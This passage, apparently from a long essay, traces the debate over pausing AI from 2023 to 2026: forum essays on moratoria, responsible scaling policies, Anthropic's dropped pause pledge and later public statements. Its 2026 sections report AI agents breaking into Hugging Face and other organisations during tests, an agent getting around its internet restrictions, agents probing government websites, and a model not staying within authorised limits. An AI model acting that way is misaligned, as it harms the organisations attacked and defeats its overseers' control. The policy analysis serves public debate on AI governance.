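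Alexander argued that even if an agreement is unlikely, governments can start to negotiate one and sign only if enough others join, a point neither side had answered. The argument that China would never agree is therefore a reason to expect failure but not much of a reason to avoid talks, unless the talks themselves create pressure to sign a bad treaty.

Barnett feared that a pause would last, which was nearly the reverse of the usual worry. Some moratoria on technology have ended quickly, such as the one in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which led to the Asilomar conference that FLI had used as its model. Others have led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning have no end in sight. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended operations at some nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension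 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

He thought a safety standard like FLI's would make this more likely. If the main fear is that an AI system will hide its intentions, no test is likely to prove it harmless, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. The overhang would make this worse, because officials who could foresee a dangerous leap at the end of a pause would have a reason to extend it. This is the best argument in the debate against the letter's wording. Cowen and Kautz had predicted that a six-month pause would last longer, and Barnett explained how that could happen even if everyone involved was sincere.

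He also argued, less convincingly, that only something like a global police state could sustain a ban for more than a few decades. By one estimate, about 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train a system as capable as a human. That much computing cost only about a million dollars in 2023, and the price halves every two or three years. To enforce a ban, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress research papers on better methods. He accepted that even this might be better than an imminent catastrophe, but he didn't think anyone had shown that one was imminent.

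Stein-Perlman and Alexander both accepted much of the argument about enforcement but rejected its conclusion. They thought that people forced to choose between a police state and ending the pause would end the pause. Alexander wrote that treaties fail because nobody signs or obeys them, and that voters who dislike AI would not accept limits on their laptops or gaming computers. He still had some sympathy for Barnett's worry, since Californians of a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively their successors banned new houses. Barnett told him by email that zoning was already in the courts in 1926, and that housing is a bad comparison because a ban on AI fails if even one country, such as Switzerland, ignores it. That supports Alexander's point at least as well as Barnett's, because a ban that a single country can ruin is more likely to collapse than to produce a world dictatorship.

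Bensinger was at the opposite end of the debate from Barnett and was much less worried about design. He wrote that he would prefer almost any proposal to the status quo, provided that it stopped progress towards AI smarter than humans. He thought the world was radically unprepared for such systems, and he wanted a long pause so that researchers could build up the field and develop less opaque kinds of AI. He disagreed with Manheim's claim that a company's announcement that it had stopped would not be credible. If DeepMind gave a concrete, detailed account of suspending frontier work, he could easily be 75% confident that it was true, though 95% would be hard.

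That is probably enough for a voluntary gesture, and it weakens the objection that nobody could have checked compliance with FLI's pause. A long halt would need more, because the one laboratory in four that is lying could be the one that matters. Belrose would also say that his condition hides the difficulty, since whether a proposal "really stops progress" depends on the details he was willing to leave to others.

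### Elmore: taking the case to the public

Elmore thought her colleagues had spent too long talking only to companies and officials. She compared AI safety with the animal welfare movement, where some groups negotiate with meat producers while others protest outside their offices, and the producers make concessions to the negotiators partly to escape the protests. AI safety had almost no protesters. She blamed this on a habit formed before 2023, when most people dismissed extinction by AI as science fiction and public campaigning would have been hopeless.

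By then it looked much less hopeless. She cited a YouGov poll from late August in which 58% of Americans supported a six-month pause, five months after the letter. She also thought "pause" was a good message because it was short, hard to misread, and moved the burden of proof to the companies. She thought "Align AI" was too complicated to explain to a crowd, and a demand to regulate AI could lead to almost anything. Public hostility might even lead companies to adopt better safeguards voluntarily.

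Elmore asked for a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models until it was safe to go on, but she thought campaigners should make the law's purpose clear and leave the wording to legislators. She and Belrose disagreed most directly about the risk of a badly executed pause, though neither wrote a reply to the other's essay. Elmore argued that such a pause would still be a fairly safe mistake, whereas Belrose thought it was the most likely kind and would be worse than none. If the overhang calculation is right, Elmore's argument is strong for a short pause that goes wrong but much weaker for a long one that collapses, and she wanted a long pause.

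She also warned that if Donald Trump came out in favour of pausing AI, his opponents might suddenly turn against the idea. She saw no way to rule this out and recommended a broad coalition, so that nobody could easily identify the cause with one party.

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma had founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, about two months after the letter, to campaign for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. Elmore later founded its US branch, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. During the debate she was still an independent organiser, as jacobjacob described her in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Nine days after her essay appeared, she led a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco against the release of models that nobody could withdraw afterwards.

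Forum readers gave her essay 263 points, the most of any essay in the debate and nearly twice as many as Belrose's. Points on a forum for people who already worry about AI are weak evidence about the merits of a strategy, but they suggest that by September 2023 a good part of this community was open to campaigning in public, which it had avoided for years.

### Where the participants changed their minds

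In a second essay, on 22 September, Manheim listed what he had learned from the debate. Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had believed, and Barnett had persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was surprised that some opponents expected AI to be safe without any special effort, and that a fair number of supporters wanted to go back to the AI that existed before GPT-4.

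Manheim came to agree with Belrose that the two sides mostly wanted the same things and differed in their predictions. People who thought alignment was going well opposed a pause, and people who thought it was going badly supported one. Manheim found this heartening because he expected open-minded people to converge as evidence about alignment accumulated. He was probably too hopeful. The debate below Belrose's essay shows that both sides could look at the same polite chatbot and draw opposite conclusions, and they would converge only if they interpreted the evidence in the same way.

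Alexander ended up willing to try a regulatory or a surgical pause, strict if other countries joined and milder if they did not. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI humanity had a better than even chance of dying out or seriously declining within a century, most likely through engineered diseases. He was therefore reluctant to risk a permanent ban, but it reassured him that a pause would probably be temporary whatever anyone intended. An online forecasting tool he used predicted transformative AI by 2040, and entering drastic limits on computing power delayed the predicted date only to 2070.

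Elmore thought he had let the opponents define the subject. She told him by email that most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one, during which researchers might solve alignment, governments might write effective rules, or, if alignment turned out to be impossible, everyone would at least stay alive. She wanted him to consider that last possibility, and felt that his summary took the development of AI for granted. The terms remained unsettled, and *Deconfusing Pauses*, a later post on the same forum, argued for distinguishing a long-term moratorium, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing AI down, which individual countries can do with ordinary regulation.

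To avoid some of these problems, the anonymous researcher at a major laboratory had suggested on 25 September that companies and governments agree in advance on the danger signs that should trigger a pause, and stop only if one appeared.

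## Responsible scaling policies: pausing only when a condition is met

Anthropic had already published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, just short of six months after the date on the pause letter. The policy committed the company to having certain safeguards ready before its models reached stated levels of dangerous capability. A company with such a policy stops training only if its own tests show that a model is becoming dangerous and the matching safeguards are missing. FLI had wanted laboratories to stop first and write the safety rules during the pause.

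Much of the idea came from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and from the center's evaluation team, ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested GPT-4 before its release. The team's general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), followed on 26 September. Under it, a developer has to decide in advance which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which safeguards those capabilities would require, how tests would catch them early, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders could tell if it broke its commitments.

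METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. People who expect dangerous models soon should expect the tests to stop training soon, while people who don't should expect the tests not to interfere. FLI's letter could not attract the second group. But the policies' appeal depends on the tests being accurate, as METR admitted, and on companies acting on the results.

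### From threshold to pause

Anthropic's (2023) policy addressed catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASL), based loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine provides.

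A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Anthropic counts what a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. A thief could probably remove its safety training for that price, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be at ASL-3.

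The policy requires different safeguards for having such a model and for letting people use it. Before training one, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and that even governments could not do so cheaply. Before releasing one, it promised that world-class experts would have tried and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must stop training if its security falls short, but only has to delay the product if the release safeguards do.

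Anthropic promised to test its models during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It would also test every three months, in case better tools had made a finished model more capable. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a buffer of about six times in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning at about 100. In the worst case, a test at 99 units finds nothing and the next one comes at 396. The remaining margin of about one and a half times lets training continue while the testers finish.

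These calculations are only as reliable as the guess about how test results relate to compute, and Anthropic acknowledged that the science of such tests was young. But the interval is sensible. At the growth rates used earlier to estimate the overhang, effective compute at the frontier grows fourfold in about six months. Anthropic was therefore promising a test roughly every six months, the length of the single pause FLI had requested.

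When a test indicates that a model is close to the next level, Anthropic checks whether the safeguards for that level are ready. If they are, it applies them and continues training. If they aren't, it must pause training and check whether the result was a false alarm. If it was, Anthropic writes better tests and updates the policy before resuming. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights and considers deleting them.

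The policy sets no maximum length for a pause. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and existing customers would keep the models they already had, much as FLI had exempted products on the market. METR was franker in its proposal about how long a pause might last. It said that the safeguards needed for an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could speed up the arrival of such an AI by automating AI research, might require scientific breakthroughs whose timing is unpredictable, so a company might have to commit to an indefinite pause. If its conditions were strict enough, a conditional pause would resemble what Yudkowsky had demanded in TIME.

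Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, promising only to do so before training a model at ASL-3. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it ruled out doing so merely because other companies' models were already dangerous.

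METR's proposal gave companies more room to cite competitors as a reason to continue. If others kept scaling, and a company had exhausted every other way of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, it might in some cases keep scaling too. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### "Pauses done right"

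Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the policy as a middle way. According to a reader's transcript under *RSPs are pauses done right*, he discussed calls for a halt on a podcast on 6 October. He expressed some sympathy for people who were frightened and wanted to stop building the technology, either indefinitely or for a set period, as the letter had asked, but said that this "extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

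Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy and had previously spent three years at MIRI, wrote that post on 14 October. He was friendlier to pause advocates than Amodei was. He thought their campaign was building useful public support for regulation but lacked a coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and so should campaign to get that condition written into responsible scaling policies. Without such a condition, he argued, they are asking for a stop, which he considered unrealistic for now.

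He described how the policies could lead to safety. Companies would adopt them voluntarily, and governments would then make them law, which is easier when most of an industry already complies. By the time models became capable of seizing power, researchers might understand their inner workings well enough to tell whether they were safe. If they could not, the law would block further scaling until they could. Companies would also accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because they would be giving up possible future profits rather than present ones.

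Hubinger's plan relies on a distinction between testing whether a model could do something dangerous and testing whether it would. He thought researchers could already do the first reliably, given enough care, but not the second. A critic objected that the testers would have to be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as anyone who would ever use it, including people with tools that did not exist yet. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim. He suggested releasing the most capable models only to partners whose tools the company could also test. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would be costly for a company that sells access to its models.

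Aguirre, of FLI, replied that the pause should still happen. He wrote that FLI had asked for it because of the race to run giant experiments without safety assurances, not because of any particular capability. The pause should end, he wrote, only once somebody had affirmatively shown that it was safe to proceed, which might be impossible. This answered Aaronson's question about when training could resume much more clearly than FLI's FAQ had, though most readers would not have taken "at least 6 months" to mean a pause that might never end.

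He also argued that the competition that keeps a company from stopping would push it to end a self-imposed pause as soon as possible, so he wanted the company to have to demonstrate safety to outsiders who could refuse to let it resume. Christiano and Hubinger agreed that governments would have to step in eventually, but Aguirre thought the policies would not be worth much until they did.

When Hubinger claimed that nobody actually liked the six-month proposal, one commenter offered to defend it. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause should last. The commenter admitted that the conditions for ending it might look very like a responsible scaling policy, but wanted training to stop until such policies were acceptable internationally. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. The commenter shared that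 intuition but didn't trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in compute, and a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths.

By this stage the two sides nearly agreed about the safeguards but still disagreed about what companies should do until they existed. FLI's request treats doubt about a model as a reason to stop, while Anthropic's policy lets training continue until a test finds cause for concern. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but Hubinger's confidence was not based on a measurement either, and a policy that allows the next step by default depends on that confidence being justified.

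### Supporters who would have preferred a pause

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its proposal, was a prominent grant-maker on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In late October, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is a good reason to be wary of his support for the policies. But he also wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause, which would not have served his family's financial interest.

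His ideal pause was much broader than FLI's. It would be global and backed by regulation, and would cover better training methods and the manufacture of the most useful chips as well as bigger models. It would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then begin again before the next dangerous step, and this cycle would perhaps continue for decades. He estimated a 10% to 90% chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon on something like the current path.

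But Karnofsky expected that campaigning for this pause would produce a partial one, with only some countries taking part, or a ban on large training runs while chips and methods kept improving. He thought an American law against training runs larger than the existing ones, with broad public support, would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would show other countries how serious the danger was. He thought a halt by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to reverse it. He held both views with little confidence, but later events support the second, since Biden's executive order on AI, which only required reporting, lasted less than fifteen months.

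Responsible scaling policies appealed to him as a compromise among people who disagreed about the risk. If they could agree that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue later about which ones. He thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the policies companies chose for themselves.

Christiano took a similar position the same month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a very good policy could cut the risk from AI about tenfold, and that a lasting, global and enforced pause that included chips would cut it further. He didn't want that pause to be the only option, because it would be costly and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure whether a pause in the West alone, with chip production continuing, would raise or lower the risk. He also thought it reasonable to complain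 about the name, on the grounds that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible".

Christiano and Karnofsky accepted more of the letter's premise than Amodei did. Both thought developers were unprepared for the systems they were heading towards, and would have favored a pause in a world that shared their priorities. Many signatories had not expected companies to agree to the letter's request, but Christiano and Karnofsky chose a weaker one because they thought companies might accept it.

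### The critics

Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI in Europe, thought the policies were worse than the ordinary practice of dangerous industries. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared METR's components with ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. An organisation that follows the standard first decides how much risk it will accept, then reduces the risk until it is below that level. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to keep the yearly chance of core damage below one in 10,000.

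Anthropic had specified which abilities would trigger its safeguards, but not how much risk would remain once they were in place. Campos pointed to its security promise, under which a state willing to spend enough could still steal an ASL-3 model. He wanted a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate the yearly probability of such a theft and its likely consequences. Without numerical estimates, he argued, a company can shift its own standards, and the people who bear the risk can't tell how large it is.

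This is a strong criticism, although any probability estimate would have been rough. Campos noted that the nuclear industry started estimating such probabilities when it had hardly any accidents to learn from. But reactor engineers could measure how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has equivalent data for an AI system that might deceive its testers. Still, even a rough estimate would have forced Anthropic to state how much risk it considered tolerable, which its policy never did.

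Campos also objected to Anthropic's emergency exception, which he called a "white knight clause." He argued that it made commitments meaningless because a company could always decide that someone less responsible was about to do something worse. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to publish with each one the regulation they thought would be sufficient.

Others suspected that the policies would keep regulation away. A commenter under Christiano's essay objected that they supported regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators, and that Anthropic counted only catastrophes a model causes directly. Bender and her co-authors had made much the same complaint about FLI. Under Hubinger's post, one reader judged from the text of Anthropic's policy that it was an excuse to continue scaling "while being respectably cautious", and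 another worried that policymakers would think too highly of it.

METR edited its proposal in response to the criticism on 26 October, a day after Campos published his essay, to state that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It explained in a footnote that readers had worried it would seem to recommend conditional pauses over an immediate one, "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". METR did not adopt Campos's demand for risk thresholds.

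The fear that the policies would block regulation has mostly not come true. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier developers and for the EU's AI Act. The claim is more convincing for the American laws, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act long before any company had a scaling policy. But Karnofsky later thought legislators had copied the idea of having a policy without coming anywhere near requiring companies to pause under stated conditions.

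### Anthropic drops the pledge

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted, in some form, for nearly two and a half years. In the autumn of 2023, the company's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in reply to the British government, called the commitment to pause scaling or delay releases "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

Anthropic weakened the promise before dropping it. A reader who later returned to Hubinger's post pointed out that the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The footnote in the first version had ruled this out. At the start of 2025, another reader noted that Anthropic still had no requirements for ASL-4, and concluded that the phrase "pauses done right" in the post's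 title was wrong for voluntary policies, though it might be roughly right for policies that governments enforce. Hubinger correctly replied that his plan had included government regulation from the start.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, believed the commitment had by then made the company's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

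On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, version 3.0. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models far outstripped its safety research, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers are to examine. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

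Karnofsky led the rewriting. In an interview quoted by a reader of *RSPs are pauses done right*, he denied that companies had ever meant to promise a pause regardless of what others did, saying "That was never the intent." His denial fits METR's proposal, which had a clause for that situation, and his own hopes in 2023. It fits Anthropic's first policy, with its footnote about other companies, much less well, and Anthropic had singled out the pause commitment in its reply to the British government. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

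His practical reasons are better. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The matching safeguards would have meant protecting the weights from the best government hackers, and he thought Anthropic could not do that in two years without pausing, possibly for years. Rivals would have carried on, and he expected the public to see a lone pause as a false alarm. The evidence about danger was too unclear to persuade anyone. More than nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, its researchers could show neither that the risk from the model was low nor that it was high.

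He also said that, because of the promise, everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring a model to have crossed the next threshold could severely damage the company, and that he felt enormous pressure to conclude it had not. He didn't think anyone had given in. But Aguirre had predicted something close to this under Hubinger's post in 2023, and it counts against any pause where the company that would lose money by stopping also judges the test results. Karnofsky concluded that companies shouldn't promise such pauses. Aguirre's conclusion, that somebody else should have the power to impose them, fits the same evidence at least as well.

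METR's clause would have made a company in this position announce that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic never had to make that announcement because it changed its policy before any test required one. Karnofsky denied that high risk from existing models had prompted the change. Anthropic followed its own procedure in making the change, but that procedure was too weak to protect its promise to pause. Christiano had warned in 2023 that the company's board could rewrite the rules without independent oversight.

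### The pauses of 2026

Less than six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work. In July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

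OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

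| | FLI's letter, 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All laboratories, together | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning for release; the largest planned run | Outside hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Training, evaluation and inference with tool use, for the most capable models |
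| For how long | At least six months | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Several weeks | Until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
| Who can verify it | Outsiders, by unstated means | Nobody named outside OpenAI | Nobody named outside Anthropic | Nobody named outside OpenAI |
| Reason | A race without adequate planning | A break-in by its agents | Break-ins during tests | An agent's escape from its internet limits |

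None of these pauses is the one FLI requested. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped in August, but each company acted on its own, and neither pause lasted close to six months. METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it examined the agents' behavior, not whether OpenAI had stopped training.

OpenAI's September pause went further than the letter in one respect, because it covered some use of existing models, which FLI had exempted. Altman had complained in 2023 that the letter left out what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, such as plugins. Three years later, OpenAI's agents caused the damage through similar connections, and the company paused work that involved them. His criticism was right, and he could have acted on it earlier.

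The pauses don't fit the responsible scaling policies very well either. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were supposed to find a dangerous ability before it caused harm. In July the harm happened during the tests, which the companies had believed were isolated from the outside world. The companies paused because of what their models had done, not because a score had crossed a threshold they had set in advance.

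OpenAI came closest to a conditional pause on 7 August. Its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "critical" level for hacking ability, and the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls until safeguards were in place, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most advanced hacking abilities restricted. Supporters of scaling policies could call this a success because the safeguards came before the release. Supporters of FLI's letter would point out that OpenAI set the level, judged the model and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

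Karnofsky had written in February that such a policy would not lead any frontier company to pause alone for a significant time. The events of the summer don't refute him, since most of the pauses followed accidents and lasted only weeks. But they weaken the broader excuse that no company can afford to stop while others continue. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in two months, and later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Google meanwhile announced its next frontier model on 30 September. Pichai had asked in 2023 what it would mean to stop if others didn't, and OpenAI can answer that better once it is clear how much ground it lost.

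OpenAI gave no date for ending the September pause. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, so it will judge for itself when the condition is met. But Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If those evaluators can see which training runs are active, they could provide the first independent confirmation that a laboratory had stopped.

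## Later statements of 2023, 2025 and 2026: what their authors changed

Amodei made the promise of outside evaluators in an essay published in September 2026. He took its central phrase from a petition by employees of the leading laboratories, the latest of three short texts that people worried about AI have signed since the pause letter. Each leaves out something that had put people off signing the 2023 letter. The drafters explained only some of their choices, and the other links to the earlier criticism are inferences from the wording.

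| | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and date | Center for AI Safety, 30 May 2023 | FLI, 22 October 2025 | Laboratory employees, 28 July 2026 |
| Request | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit development | Help build the tools for a slowdown |
| Object | AI in general | Superintelligence | AI that does AI research |
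| Trigger | None | Starts at once; ends with scientific consensus and public support | None stated |
| Addressee | Nobody in particular | Nobody named, though a ban needs governments | The US government |
| Signatories | Hundreds of AI experts and public figures | Over 50,000 people | 1,324 employees by early August |
| Company endorsement | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed | No leading laboratory | OpenAI and Anthropic |
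| Main criticism | Costs the companies nothing and neglects present harms | Futile, and a threat to progress | Too little, or a way for the industry to govern itself |

### One sentence without a request

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Other signatories included Hinton and Gates, who had both thought a pause unworkable; Horvitz, who had preferred the AAAI letter; and Aaronson, who had asked how anyone would know when to start training again.

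David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree with it. In an accompanying note, the center wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks and that it wanted to make this easier. Tegmark described the purpose of the pause letter in nearly the same way. But FLI had also demanded a pause, and most of the company heads' criticism that spring was about that demand. The single sentence set no threshold or pause length and required no inspectors, so it gave them much less to object to.

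The number of people who refused to sign in March but signed in May is good evidence that they had objected more to the pause than to the warning about AI's risks. It's weaker evidence of how seriously the company heads took that warning, since signing required almost nothing of them. Sceptics suspected public relations, or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Gebru objected to warnings from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". She had even less reason to like the center's statement than FLI's letter, because it dropped propaganda and lost jobs and kept only extinction. Hendrycks, the center's director, answered much as FLI had, saying that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

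Governments responded favourably. Rishi Sunak shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Jean-Pierre, who had chuckled in March at the question about everyone dying, now said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Neither made a commitment, and they had not been asked for one.

### A ban with conditions for lifting it

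FLI's next major text on the subject, the Statement on Superintelligence, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. FLI explained in the preamble that many leading companies meant to build such systems within a decade, and that it wanted everyone to know how many experts and public figures opposed the rush. In a press release, it complained that the companies were doing this without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasted the statement with the 2023 letter, describing it as a demand for a global ban rather than a temporary pause.

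Much of the argument over the pause letter had been about the words "at least" six months. The 2025 text sets no end date for its ban but states the conditions for lifting it. FLI did not say that it had its earlier critics in mind, but the wording addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that six months was too short and Aaronson's question about when training could resume. It also calls for the long halt that Cowen and Kautz had feared. Mowshowitz had asked FLI in 2023 to say so openly if it wanted a full halt, which it did in 2025.

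The 2025 statement also drops the GPT-4 threshold. That threshold would have been pointless after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and it had always covered models that few people feared. Ng had argued that the pause would deprive schools and hospitals of a better GPT-4. That argument is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence, at least for anyone who shares his view that superintelligence is decades away.

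A ban on superintelligence is harder to police, though, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, as they can its compute. To enforce the ban, governments would have to stop developers short of superintelligence, at a limit they could measure, and would then be arguing about thresholds again. In its proposal for an international agreement, published the same year, MIRI tried to fill in details that FLI left out.

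FLI's conditions for lifting the ban are also difficult to measure. A scientific consensus that included both LeCun and Bengio could take a very long time, and Barnett's doubt that any test could prove an AI harmless applies here too. The second condition in effect gives the public a veto, which is consistent with the earlier complaint about "unelected tech leaders", and FLI had reason to expect the public to use it. In FLI's polling, which a reader quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), about 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The other 31% gave neither answer, and the poll came from FLI, which wanted the ban.

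FLI collected more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, according to Akhil. The Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also mentioned Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Elmore had wanted roughly this kind of coalition in 2023, so that nobody could tie the cause to one party.

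Hinton signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, although he had refused to sign the pause letter because China would carry on. That objection applies equally to a prohibition that no government has negotiated. He may have thought the danger was closer by 2025, or he may have become more willing to say what ought to happen without expecting it, which was how Bengio had justified signing in 2023.

Others still thought the idea futile. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* described the ban as a well-meant attempt to halt technological progress, and as "potentially dangerous". LeCun's earlier warning about obscurantism applies more strongly to this ban than to a six-month pause, because a ban that ends only with a consensus might never end.

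### The employees' petition

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were themselves talking about slowing down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic argued for giving the world a way to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself.

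A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, published *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

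Hassabis had asked who would monitor a pause, and Pichai had seen no way to carry one out without governments. The employees address that difficulty by asking for the means to make a slowdown possible, without claiming that one is possible today.

Mowshowitz praised the drafters for separating preparation from a call to stop, and for what he took to be a deliberate change from "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" to "pacing". He also approved of leaving the dangers vague, because people could then sign without accepting any particular theory of how AI might go wrong. He would have been more explicit about existential risk, but he thought the drafters could hardly have said more without losing signatories. He doesn't quote the drafters on their reasons, but his reading fits his complaint that the pause letter had mixed worries about propaganda with worries about extinction.

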